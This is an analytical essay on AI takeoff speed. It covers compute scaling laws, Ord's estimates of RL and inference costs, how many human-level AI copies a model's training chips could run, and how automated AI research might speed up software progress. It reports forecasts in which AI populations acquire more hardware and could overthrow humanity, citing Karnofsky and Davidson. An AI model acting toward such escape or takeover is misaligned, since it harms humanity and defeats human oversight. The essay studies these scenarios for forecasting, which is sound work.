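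| 3× | 1.7× | 16% | 18% |
| 10× | 3.2× | 30% | 34% |
| 100× | 10× | 51% | 56% |

Halving the prediction error above the floor takes about 88 times the compute with the original constants and about 49 times with the corrected ones, so a hundredfold increase slightly more than halves it. Tripling the compute removes about a third as much error as a hundredfold increase does, and tripling it again removes the same percentage of the remaining error above the floor. The curve doesn't bend at any particular size, so evidence of a critical size would have to come from what models can do.

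These percentages can make the improvement seem larger than it is. For Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives a total loss of 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor. A hundred times more compute would lower the total to 1.89.

### Why a hundredfold became the yardstick

The factor of one hundred comes from the history of OpenAI's models, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord notes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), and nothing in the formula singles it out. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 took about 100 times more compute for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Ord's earlier essay for Forethought, *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), gives a slightly lower figure of about 70 times per step, from 4 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2 to 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4.

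Each of these steps brought an obvious improvement, and a hundredfold increase in compute became shorthand for one clear gain. *CoT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds*, a LessWrong discussion from before GPT-5 existed, assumes that GPT-5 will have 100 times the training compute of GPT-4.

The shorthand is a weak measure of how much compute the next gain requires, because OpenAI chose how far apart to space its models. A factor of 70 to 100 was enough for an obvious improvement, but a factor of ten or twenty might also have been enough to notice. The version numbers have also stopped tracking compute. One commenter on Ord's post estimated that GPT-4.5 used about 15 times the compute of GPT-4 and thought GPT-5 involved no increase.

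Algorithms also improved between versions, and Ord cites an estimate that this cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Over the nearly three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4, that comes to a factor of about 20, which would make the whole step more than a thousandfold in effective compute. If so, a hundredfold increase in hardware alone would produce a smaller improvement than the one people remember between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

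The assumption that one GPT generation equals the distance from human-level to superhuman AI is also a guess. If the distance is two generations, the step takes ten thousand times as much compute. *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* gives a similar factor of about one hundred for the width of the human range, but that is a different quantity, and the agreement may be a coincidence.

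### What the same gain costs by other routes

Since 2024, developers have relied less on bigger pretraining runs and more on longer reasoning and reinforcement learning (RL). Letting a model reason longer before it answers increases the compute needed to run it. In RL, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to the right answers. Ord tried to work out how much compute each would need to match one GPT-sized gain.

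He started from a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They plot scores on the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for high-school students, against the compute spent on RL and against the compute spent on answering. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord judged that each covers about a hundredfold increase. The increase in inference took the score from roughly 20 to 80 per cent, while the increase in RL took it only from about 33 to 66. At that rate, climbing from 20 to 80 per cent by RL alone requires two hundredfold increases, or 10,000 times the compute. A later chart that includes o3, o1's successor, fits this fairly well, with four orders of magnitude of RL raising the score from about 26 to 88 per cent. Ord gives the same 10,000-to-100 ratio in an Oxford preprint, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*

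To include pretraining in the comparison, he used estimates by the researcher Andy Jones and by Epoch AI that about 1,000 times more inference improves performance as much as 100 times more training. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so it would take about 1,000,000 times more RL to match that improvement.

The inference ratio affects how much of an overhang remains at the next level. On a rough estimate, the chips that trained GPT-4 could have run about 1,250 copies of it. If each copy needs 1,000 times more compute to reach the next level, the same chips can run only one. The developer then has to choose between a large population at the present level and a single system at the next.

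Scaling up RL added little to total training compute while RL was a tiny part of it. If RL uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, ten times more RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that the company had reached this point with Grok 4 in July 2025. Ord calculated that a further millionfold increase would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips in xAI's data centre with five new data centres of the same size. He concluded that AI companies may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, but conceded in the discussion that followed that he had put this a bit more strongly than he intended.

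### Objections to Ord's ratios

Readers on LessWrong, where the post appeared as *How Well Does RL Scale* (2025), disputed both the interpretation and the mathematics. One pointed out that extra thinking time eventually stops helping, and argued that RL raises the level at which this happens. GPT-5 is much better than GPT-4 even when both use a great deal of inference, so the two aren't approaching the same limit. The reader asked whether xAI could match the finished Grok 4 by giving the pre-RL version 100 times more inference. Ord answered that RL helps mostly by letting a model make good use of longer reasoning, which users then pay for every time.

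In effect, this reply concedes that inference can't replace training beyond a certain range. A participant in *CoT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds* gave the extreme example that "no amount of inference compute can make GPT-2 solve AIME". Another replied that nobody had trained GPT-2 to reason step by step, and that a model of its size might do far better with such training. Both could be right. An exchange rate of 1,000 for 100 makes sense only for a model that can already use the extra time effectively.

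Ord had linked RL's poor returns to how little a model learns from each attempt, often a single right-or-wrong signal after thousands of tokens. The mathematical objection was that a constant inefficiency shifts the curve sideways without changing its exponent. RL might need 10,000 times more compute than pretraining to reach any given score, but each further multiplication of compute would still bring as much improvement as it does in pretraining. The returns themselves are worse only if the amount learned per unit of compute keeps declining as training goes on.

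The reader who raised this thought that it does decline, partly because harder problems need longer answers, but guessed that RL is worse than pretraining by a power of 1.5 to 2, whereas Ord's figures imply a power of 3. A hundredfold increase would become 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold under the reader's guess, and a millionfold under Ord's figures.

Ord accepted that his explanation didn't quite fit and worked out part of a better one. The answers of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, grew steadily during training from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If answers keep lengthening at a constant rate, total compute grows as the square of the number of training steps, so a hundred times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. Developers might avoid this by limiting how long the answers get.

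Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with much of Ord's analysis but considers the data too sparse to support the 10,000-fold figure, which depends on slopes read from a handful of points on unlabelled axes. The slope also depends on the training method. In one comparison, at a much smaller scale than o1, a newer RL method raised scores more than twice as much as an older one for the same multiplication of compute. Doubling the RL slope in Ord's charts would make scores rise as fast with RL compute as with inference compute, and would cut his millionfold figure to a thousandfold.

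Epoch AI adds that better software and chips have been cutting the price of reaching a fixed level of ability by very roughly five to ten times a year. At that pace, a thousandfold increase in inference cost would be offset in three to five years, which is fast for an industry but much slower than a takeoff within weeks.

Ord's concern about the cost was partly commercial. He noted that a typical subscriber pays less than a dollar a day, and that few would pay a thousand dollars a day for a model one generation better. His critic on LessWrong expected customers to pay more as models became able to complete longer and more valuable tasks.

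Results since then partly support both of them. Genewein and colleagues list AI runs that constructed a proof for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and others that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that compute had stopped producing intelligence. But they also describe such tasks as achievable today only at steep cost, and expect cheaper computing to make them routine. That steep cost fits Ord's prediction that inference bills would rise.

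### Weeks or years

A debate on LessWrong in 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4, shows how much of this disagreement is about software. Jacob Cannell, who had written at length about the efficiency of the brain, argued that training a human-level AI takes about as much computation as a human brain performs while learning, which he put at around 10^25 operations. He thought superintelligence requires far more, but didn't say how much. GPT-4 had used perhaps 10^25 FLOP, and he considered it only a "proto-AGI". He didn't think it would be feasible to reach 10^27 FLOP or more any time soon. A single training run would also take at least a few months, so a transition that requires a new run could not happen in a few weeks.

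Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster then working at OpenAI, accepted much of this. He was willing to assume that Moore's law was over and that the brain already uses its operations efficiently. He still expected human-level AI to be "weeks rather than years" from superintelligence, by which he meant AI significantly more competent than the best people who ever lived at every relevant intellectual task. He thought the gains would come mostly from better software on existing machines.

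Kokotajlo compared Cannell to a bird enthusiast in 1900 who declares that aeroplanes will never outcompete pigeons because birds are so efficient. Aeroplanes may still use more energy per kilogram carried than birds, but they are far more useful. Kokotajlo thinks the efficiency that matters is how much a system can achieve with a given amount of money or compute, and an efficient brain doesn't limit that.

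Cannell replied that efficiency in this broad sense depends on the narrower kinds he had analysed. He also maintained that essentially all recent progress had come from hardware and from spending more on it, and he dismissed most attempts to measure progress in software. This was the weakest part of his case. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has grown threefold a year over the past decade, with some estimates at sixfold, which is far too much to ignore when the dispute is over a factor of one hundred. However, human researchers did most of the work behind those yearly gains, and Kokotajlo's timeline of weeks would require much faster progress.

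Cannell and another participant also disagreed about whether a $100 billion training run was feasible soon. Cannell started from a training budget of about $1 billion and estimated that a hundredfold increase would occupy 50 million top-end chips for a month, when Nvidia was shipping well under a million a year. The other participant thought a $100 billion run within a few years was more likely than not, because that was only about a third of Google's annual revenue. Cannell then changed his wording from "not really an option" to "seems unlikely anytime soon".

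Ordinary growth in training compute complicates both positions. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year after GPT-4, they passed 10^27 FLOP around the middle of 2026, and nobody had to increase compute a hundredfold all at once. But Cannell's calculation about chips is the relevant one for a developer who reaches human level and wants the next hundredfold immediately.

Kokotajlo's argument for a short transition depends on whether AI can improve software quickly enough to avoid paying for a hundredfold increase in hardware. It doesn't depend on a critical model size, since he never argued that a slightly larger model would be enough. Cannell's figures for chips and training runs don't establish whether AI can improve software that quickly.

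### From prediction error to ability

The main objection to deriving the hundredfold estimate from scaling laws is that these laws describe how well a model predicts text, and nobody knows how much a given fall in prediction error increases its ability.

Even the compute needed to reduce the error depends on how one measures error, so the returns to scale can look terrible or quite respectable. Ord's *Scaling Paradox* uses the formula that OpenAI published in 2020, in which error falls as compute to the power −0.05, with no floor. Under that formula, halving the error takes about a million times more compute. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, halving the error *above the floor* takes about 49 times more. No amount of compute would halve Chinchilla's total error, since the floor makes up more than nine tenths of it.

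Prediction error can also fall without any useful gain. In the discussion of his RL post, Ord imagined a model that learns from Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes. With more training, it would keep getting better at predicting its text, but ten times as many nursery rhymes would teach it nothing worth knowing. He suspected that real training had begun to look a little like this. GPT-4-level models had already learned from most of the books ever written, and more forum posts might lower their error without teaching them much.

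A small drop in average error could also bring a large gain in ability. Most of the words in a mathematical proof are routine, and only a few express the key idea. A model that began to get those few right would barely lower its average error, but it would be finding proofs rather than imitating them. Ord similarly writes that real-world impact may grow much faster than the standard measures of quality. A modestly better model might be worth vastly more money if it can work alone instead of needing constant supervision.

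Genewein and colleagues consider two simple possible relations between compute and ability. If each equal gain in ability requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, exponential growth in compute produces only steady progress. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially too. They think the truth could be either of these or anything in between, and they point out that simple scaling laws have sometimes broken down. The smooth curve in the table is compatible with both possibilities, and even with a sudden threshold in ability, so it doesn't rule out that a tripled budget would be enough. But the scaling laws provide no evidence for a threshold at three times the compute or at any other multiple, so anyone who expects one needs evidence about abilities.

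## The view that many copies are enough

A developer that can't afford the next hundredfold increase in compute still has the chips that trained its last model. If that model is about as capable as a person, the developer can use those chips to run many copies of it. Some writers think this would transform the world even if no smarter model followed.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, that an AI population with human-like skills and roughly the size of humanity would be a civilization-level problem even without superintelligence. He was writing for people who found it hard to take superintelligence seriously. He compared the AI population to a huge, fast-growing group of highly skilled humans on another planet who attack ours using only the internet.

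### Estimates of the number of copies

Karnofsky took his figures from a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who used comparisons with biology to estimate how much compute human-level AI would need. He assumed that the first such system takes 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP per second to run. The training compute could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, or several hundred million copies for one year. He puts that many copies at 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population and more than 1,000 times the staff of Google. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more cheaply, so there might soon be billions of them.

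In a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, estimated how many tasks GPT-4 could work on at once using the chips that trained it. He assumed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP over four months, which means the chips performed about 3 × 10^18 FLOP per second. If OpenAI followed the Chinchilla rule, processing a token with GPT-4 takes about 10^12 FLOP. The training chips could therefore process three million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 tasks at ten tokens per second each.

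Davidson then assumed that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would each have ten times the parameters and data of the previous model. GPT-5 could then do three million tasks in parallel, and GPT-6 could do 30 million. If GPT-6 turned out to be as good at AI research as an average OpenAI researcher, the company's research workforce would grow about 100,000-fold. Davidson's best guess was that it could then take less than a year for AI to become powerful enough to overthrow humanity easily, without any break in the smooth trend of progress.

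Davidson's figure of 300,000 is much larger than the estimate of about 1,250 copies of GPT-4, which also assumed the original training chips. The figures differ because Davidson counts tasks, while the other estimate counts copies of the model's parameters, each of which fills about eight chips. One copy can work on many tasks at once, and the two figures agree if each copy handles about 240. Davidson notes that the chips wouldn't have enough memory for 300,000 separate copies.

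A LessWrong post from April 2024, *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, uses the measured speed of a chip instead. One Nvidia H100 can generate about 2,000 tokens per second with Llama 3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta trained on a cluster of about 24,000 H100s. If each worker needs 40 tokens per second, one chip can run 50 workers and the cluster can run 1.2 million. The post assumes that similar ratios will hold for a human-level model and argues that a million copies working together could amount to a superintelligence as soon as training ends.

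### A worked example

Take a model with 10^12 parameters and 2 × 10^13 tokens of training data. By the formula for training compute, it costs

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

which is about a quarter of the compute behind Grok 4, the largest training run on record in figures that Epoch AI published. Running the model takes two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token. The same compute therefore yields

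(1.2 × 10^26) / (2 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^13 tokens

A worker that writes ten tokens per second without stopping produces about 3.2 × 10^8 tokens in a year. The training compute could run about 190,000 of these workers for a year.

Model size cancels out of this calculation. With *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, training takes 6*ND* operations and running the model takes 2*N* per token, so the compute used for training can always generate 3*D* tokens. A larger model brings more workers only because its developer trains it on more data. If model size and data grow in proportion, a hundredfold increase in compute brings ten times as many workers, as in Davidson's extrapolation.

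It also matters whether an estimate counts compute or chips. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the compute used to train the 70-billion-parameter version would run 1.2 million workers for only about eleven days. But the chips can keep running the workers for as long as Meta is willing to pay for electricity and give up other uses of them.

Karnofsky's figure is about 1,700 times the 190,000 in the example because his training run is about 8,300 times larger, even though each of his workers needs five times as much compute. A developer who followed the Chinchilla rule with 10^30 FLOP would build a model about 90 times larger than the one in the example, and running it would take far more compute than Karnofsky assumed.

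| | Worked example | Karnofsky's assumptions | Chinchilla rule with Karnofsky's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10^26 | 10^30 | 10^30 |
| Compute per worker (FLOP per second) | 2 × 10^13 | 10^14 | 1.8 × 10^15 |
| Workers for one year | 190,000 | 320 million | 17 million |

Developers could achieve Karnofsky's combination by training a smaller model on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, which makes it cheaper to run. But to get his running cost at ten tokens per second, they would need a model with 5 × 10^12 parameters and about 3 × 10^16 training tokens, some 1,700 times as many as in the example. Internet text is close to exhausted, so nearly all of that data would have to come from elsewhere, such as the model's own practice. Much better algorithms could also make his running cost achievable.

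*Counting AGIs*, a survey of such estimates from November 2024, describes a similar disagreement between Davidson and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. Aschenbrenner expects better algorithms to keep the cost per token roughly flat as models improve, and points out that GPT-4 in 2024 cost less to use than GPT-3 did when it came out. If so, a hundredfold increase in training compute brings a hundred times as many workers rather than ten times as many, and he expects perhaps 100 million human equivalents. The survey adds that lower training costs only make human-level AI arrive sooner, while lower running costs increase the number of copies when it arrives.

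### How many tokens a day's work takes

All these estimates depend on how many tokens per second count as one person's work. *Counting AGIs* lists several rates: about 13 for Davidson's ten words per second, about 5 for average reading speed, 1.7 for Aschenbrenner's figure for a person's internal monologue, and 1.2 for average typing speed. At typing speed, the worked example yields 1.6 million workers instead of 190,000.

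An AI system may also need many more tokens than a person to do the same job, because it makes mistakes, corrects them and tries approaches that a professional would skip. *Counting AGIs* considers a range from no extra tokens to 10,000 times as many. If the work takes 100 times as many tokens, the 190,000 workers in the example become 1,900. That is fewer than the roughly 10,000 people who work at the leading AI companies, according to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025).

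The same article gives some evidence on the real multiplier. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and one million tokens. An hour at ten tokens per second is 36,000 tokens, so GPT-5 used about 3 to 28 times that many.

| Tokens needed, compared with a worker at ten tokens per second | Workers for one year in the example |
|---|---|
| The same | 190,000 |
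| 3 times (GPT-5, low end) | 68,000 |
| 28 times (GPT-5, high end) | 6,800 |
| 100 times | 1,900 |
| 1,000 times | 190 |

Epoch AI used these measurements to estimate how many digital workers OpenAI could run using only the chips it had already set aside for serving its models. It estimated that the company generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at around 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so this output would equal the work of 80 million digital workers. The estimate based on software tasks was 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

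A blog post, *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), gives almost the same number, 6.8 million, but for the whole world. It assumes each worker generates 100 tokens per second for 40 hours a week. That is twelve times what Epoch AI allows for human thought, though well within the range that GPT-5 used on software tasks. The estimates are therefore sensitive to how many tokens a worker is assumed to generate. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, singles out a related variable, the number of tokens per unit of useful work, as poorly measured.

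Current models cannot do some work, however many tokens they use. Epoch AI stresses that the 7 million workers in its estimate can do only tasks that AI can already complete. In November 2026, it tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its general index of AI ability. Today's copies are therefore not yet the human-level workers that Karnofsky and Davidson had in mind. The estimates show how many such workers there could be once a model of similar cost reaches human level.

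Memory can also limit how many copies run at once. A model has to keep its working data for each task in fast memory, and long tasks need a lot of memory. If the data for one task fills a tenth of a chip's memory, the chip can't work on more than ten such tasks at once, however fast it does arithmetic. Newer chips have eased this problem. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

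### Expensive reasoning and a gradual start

Karnofsky's and Davidson's estimates predate models that reason at length, and the first of these were expensive to run. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, its most expensive setting cost around $3,000 per task. A million tasks would have cost $3 billion, so a developer whose first human-level system was as expensive as o3 could hardly have afforded to run hundreds of millions of copies.

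Prices have fallen a lot since then. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. o3 had attempted different tasks, but if the price of its results fell by a factor of 5 to 13 each year, the range that recent studies report, the $3,000 task would cost $18 to $120 two years later.

Long reasoning could still make the transition more gradual, because it lets people preview the next model's abilities by spending much more on inference. Suppose the model in the worked example falls one generation short of human level and can make up the difference with 1,000 times more inference. Its training compute would then support 190 human-level workers for a year instead of 190,000. Governments and companies would see what was coming while human-level AI was still rare. The number of workers would grow over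 the next few years as running costs fell.

*Counting AGIs* makes the same argument, that using long reasoning could bring human-level AI sooner but reduce the initial number of copies. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* similarly allows that a team of weaker models might reach human level together. Human-level AI would then arrive earlier but need more hardware per worker, leaving a smaller overhang.

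The next model would still cause a jump in the number of workers. If it has ten times as many parameters and reaches human level without the extra reasoning, each worker would need a thousandth as many tokens, and each token would take ten times as much compute. Switching to the new model on the same chips would therefore multiply the number of workers by 100. More efficient reasoning in the old model would make the jump smaller, so the transition is smoothest if developers improve that efficiency between generations.

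A preview is possible only if the older model can do the task at all. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, sees some reason to think that new models can reach certain scores that would have been almost impossible for an earlier model, however much was spent. Such abilities would arrive with the new model at its ordinary running cost. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a LessWrong post, raises the related possibility that a single $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query can't. In that case, a few very expensive answers could matter a great deal before AI workers become numerous.

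### How fast running costs fall

The main reply to the objection about cost is that running costs don't stay high for long. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used a large dataset of benchmark running costs to show that the price of a given score from leading models fell about five- to tenfold a year in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI estimated a 13-fold annual fall in a September 2026 article. The rate depends heavily on the chosen milestone, and an earlier Epoch AI analysis found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year.

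Prices can fall faster than the compute needed to do the work, because competition forces companies to accept smaller profits. Smaller profits don't let the same chips run more AI workers. Genewein and colleagues distinguish prices from compute costs and estimate that the compute cost of a fixed workload falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and slightly less than $1,000 in ten.

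Better hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in that estimate, which a developer gets only by buying new chips. On the chips it already owns, better algorithms would roughly triple its number of workers each year. At that rate, making up for a hundredfold increase in tokens would take a little over four years. By then, the human researchers who now improve the algorithms might have a great deal of help from AI.

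Gundlach and colleagues also warn that much of the progress on benchmarks has come from using more expensive models. The cost of a given level of ability falls over time, but the cost of the best available ability may not. Genewein and colleagues expect this to matter most where people compete. In cyber-defence, for example, cheaper AI leads both attackers and defenders to use more of it, and a defender can't rely on last year's model. Developers might also use much of their new compute for research rather than running AI workers.

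An agent's hourly cost also varies with the length of the job. Ord compared agents' costs with the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would need. He found that each model has a "sweet spot", the task length at which it does an hour's worth of human work most cheaply. Up to that point, doubling the spending more than doubles the length of task the model can complete, and beyond it the returns diminish. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore do better to run many agents near their sweet spot than a few on much longer tasks, provided the work can be divided into tasks of the right length.

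### Whether many minds add up to a better one

Some work resists being cut up. Suppose that a tenth of a project consists of steps that have to happen in order, and that any number of workers can share the rest. With *n* workers, the project goes

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/*n*)

times faster. Ten workers make it about five times faster, but a million can't quite make it ten times faster.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a factory with twice the inputs can double its output by doing the same thing twice, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work produces almost nothing of value, because everyone can already use the first team's result. Doubling the number of researchers therefore doesn't guarantee twice the progress, and it helps only if somebody can divide the problem so that they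 do different things.

Copies of one model seem especially likely to repeat each other's work. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a crucial idea, a million independent attempts will find it about 63 per cent of the time. But identical models tend to have the same blind spots, so their attempts aren't fully independent. Even a billion attempts won't find an idea that is beyond the model's reach, and METR's point about scores that were out of reach at any price suggests that this limit is real. Genewein and colleagues similarly observe that giving more compute to a crude search fails in nearly every realistic domain, even chess, and that the big gains have come from searching more cleverly.

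Readers of *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* raised much the same doubt in 2024. One asked "does intelligence stack?" and whether 100,000 copies of GPT-4 working together would be as smart as GPT-7. The reader answered that they apparently would not, and that even human-level copies would resemble a human organisation, which does far more work than one person without being much smarter. Another reader noted that the world already has eight billion human intelligences and asked why a few million more should be transformative.

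The reply was that most people are busy keeping civilization running, while the copies could all work on AI. The second reader was unconvinced, because if AI research were the most valuable thing for a million new minds to do, a large share of humanity should already be doing it. That objection overestimates how many people can do the work at present. Epoch AI's 7 million workers would be well under 1 per cent of the world's workforce, but they would outnumber the staff of the leading AI companies by about 700 to one. Forethought also expects automated AI researchers to outnumber the leading human ones by orders of magnitude soon after such automation becomes possible.

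It is harder to say how much more those researchers would achieve, because direct measurements are scarce. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, citing figures from OpenAI, reports that a 40-fold increase in spending on compute tripled the hours of work. If that relationship held generally, doubling the spending would raise output by about 23 per cent, and Davidson's 100,000-fold increase in researchers would produce only about 30 times as much work.

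That is a large extrapolation from one comparison, which also doesn't isolate the effect of the number of agents. Human supervision was probably part of the problem, since people still had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Fully human-level copies wouldn't need that help. OpenAI's researchers have kept adding agents. According to Epoch AI, their use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026. Tunguz suspects this is partly because they don't pay for the agents themselves and are afraid of falling behind their colleagues.

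One advantage copies do have over an equally large group of people is speed, which shortens the steps that have to happen in order. Davidson notes that OpenAI could run 100,000 researchers at 100 times human speed instead of ten million at human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 per cent of its compute. Workers who think 50 times faster could speed up the project above by a factor of up to 500 instead of ten, unless some steps are experiments that take a fixed time.

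A developer can run fewer copies at higher speed, but only up to a point. A model generates tokens one after another, so the hardware limits how fast a single instance can run. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* cites a specialised chip that runs one instance of a 70-billion-parameter model at 300 tokens per second, 30 times the rate in the worked example.

Copies can also share what they learn. A reader of that post doubted that a developer could merge a million separately trained copies into one, because training a model on a new task tends to make it slightly worse at others. Another reader replied that developers already train single models across thousands of machines that are always slightly out of sync. This reader imagined a system in which each copy would send a few kilobytes of text to a central training cluster whenever it encountered something new or difficult, and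 would regularly download an updated model. No copy would ever be more than a few hours behind, whereas a person who wants to pass on a skill has to teach it.

The first reader objected that identical copies waste the chance to specialise. A model trained only on genetic sequences would predict them better than a model of the same size that had also learned computer code. But the more the copies specialise, the less of their learning they can share directly. Human organisations get much of their collective intelligence from people who know different things. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far near-identical models can gain in the same way, but they expect the copies to need less bureaucracy than people, since an AI chief executive could talk to every employee.

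Genewein and colleagues make the strongest case that many copies are enough. They accept that running more instances doesn't make any one of them more intelligent, but they ask the reader to imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's systems. They find it hard to argue that this would not be superintelligence. They are uncertain whether developers can keep increasing compute for long enough to get there.

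Their own benchmark for superintelligence is beating tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on one problem, which gives a rough idea of how many copies are needed. Thirty thousand experts would put in 300,000 years of work. The 190,000 workers in the example never stop, so in one year they do about 830,000 years of work at ordinary human hours. If each task takes 100 times more tokens, they do only about 8,300 years of work, far short of 300,000.

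Even the larger total assumes that each copy is as good as an expert. If each is only as good as the median person, no number of them could replace specialists on a problem that only specialists understand. But AI abilities are uneven, so a large group of copies could outperform whole research fields in some subjects while remaining ordinary in others.

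## The view that better software supplies the missing factor

A developer with a large workforce of AI researchers would probably set them to improving AI. Forecasters who expect a short transition for this reason can accept that going beyond human level takes a hundred or even ten thousand times more compute. But they mean effective compute, which can come from better algorithms as well as more chips. If the AI researchers improved the algorithms quickly enough, the developer could go beyond human level using the data centres it already has.

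### How long a hundredfold takes

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes two years. The table shows how long it would take with only some of the sources of that growth, or with the higher estimate they cite for algorithmic progress.

| What grows | Yearly factor | Time for a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware per dollar only | 1.5 | 11.4 years |
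| Algorithms only | 3 | 4.2 years |
| Algorithms only, higher estimate | 6 | 2.6 years |
| Everything, rounded | 10 | 2 years |
| Everything, with the higher estimate for algorithms | 22.5 | 1.5 years |

If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer that can't get more chips would need four years to gain a factor of a hundred from algorithms alone, which is not a short takeoff. The view therefore depends on AI speeding up algorithms research. If algorithmic progress were ten times faster, the same gain would take five months.

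The rate at which algorithms improve is uncertain. Forethought cites an Epoch AI analysis which found that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. The cost of running models fell faster, though not only because of software. Forethought chooses a rate between the two, with efficiency doubling every six months. At that rate, efficiency would increase fourfold in a year and a hundredfold in 3.3 years. Forethought also argues that such figures leave out much of what matters, because the most valuable software advances let models do new things instead of doing old things more efficiently.

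### Davidson's difficulty gap

In January 2023 Davidson published a model of takeoff that includes this feedback from AI into AI research. It starts from the "difficulty gap", the extra effective compute needed to get from AI that could do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. Davidson's distribution for the gap runs from one to nine orders of magnitude and peaks around four, a factor of ten thousand.

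The evidence constrains that number only loosely. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that explained the model at length, calls the considerations behind it "hand-wavy", which seems right. The largest AI systems of 2022 had used about 10^24 FLOP, and the median estimate Davidson took for human-level AI was around 10^35. The AI of 2022 seemed far from doing 20 per cent of jobs, so he took three orders of magnitude off the distance, which left nine as the upper end. For the lower end, he considered people of limited ability, who can perhaps do 20 per cent of jobs with brains that differ from those of the cleverest people by much less than a factor of ten. But AI could already write better essays than some of those people, so the comparison may mislead. The two orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and GPT-4 also looked too small to cover the whole distance.

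With this gap of four orders of magnitude, Davidson expected the change from AI that can do 20 per cent of jobs to AI that can do 100 per cent to take about three years. Steady tenfold growth each year would take four years to close the gap. Help from AI and a surge of investment shorten that by about a year, with most of the acceleration coming near the end.

He then expected only one to twelve months between AI that can do all cognitive tasks as well as a professional and AI that far surpasses people at them. His main reason was that human-level AI would increase the effort going into software more than tenfold. Software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, so if ten times the effort made progress ten times as fast, efficiency would improve a hundredfold in eight months.

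In a rough calculation, Davidson supposes that 20,000 good researchers double software efficiency every two years, which makes 40,000 researcher-years per doubling. By the time human-level AI arrives, a doubling takes a hundred times as much work, or four million researcher-years, because the easy ideas have already been found. A developer that trained its system with 10^32 FLOP over four months could then use a tenth of its training chips to run 100 million AI researchers. Dividing the work among them gives two weeks for the next doubling, and Davidson allows about a month. A workforce that large can make up for the hundredfold increase in difficulty, provided that all of its members can work on software at once without getting in each other's way.

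### Greenblatt's six orders of magnitude

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a more aggressive forecast in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* His median forecast is that software improvements will add six orders of magnitude of effective compute in the first year after AI fully automates AI research, if the AI company goes as fast as it can. He counts research as fully automated if removing all but five or ten of the humans would slow progress by less than 5 per cent.

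Six orders of magnitude would supply three steps of a hundredfold each, one every four months on average. Greenblatt equates this with about five years of ordinary AI progress, at roughly fifteenfold a year. This comparison understates the acceleration, because ordinary progress includes new chips and rising budgets. Algorithms alone, at threefold a year, would take more than twelve years to improve a millionfold.

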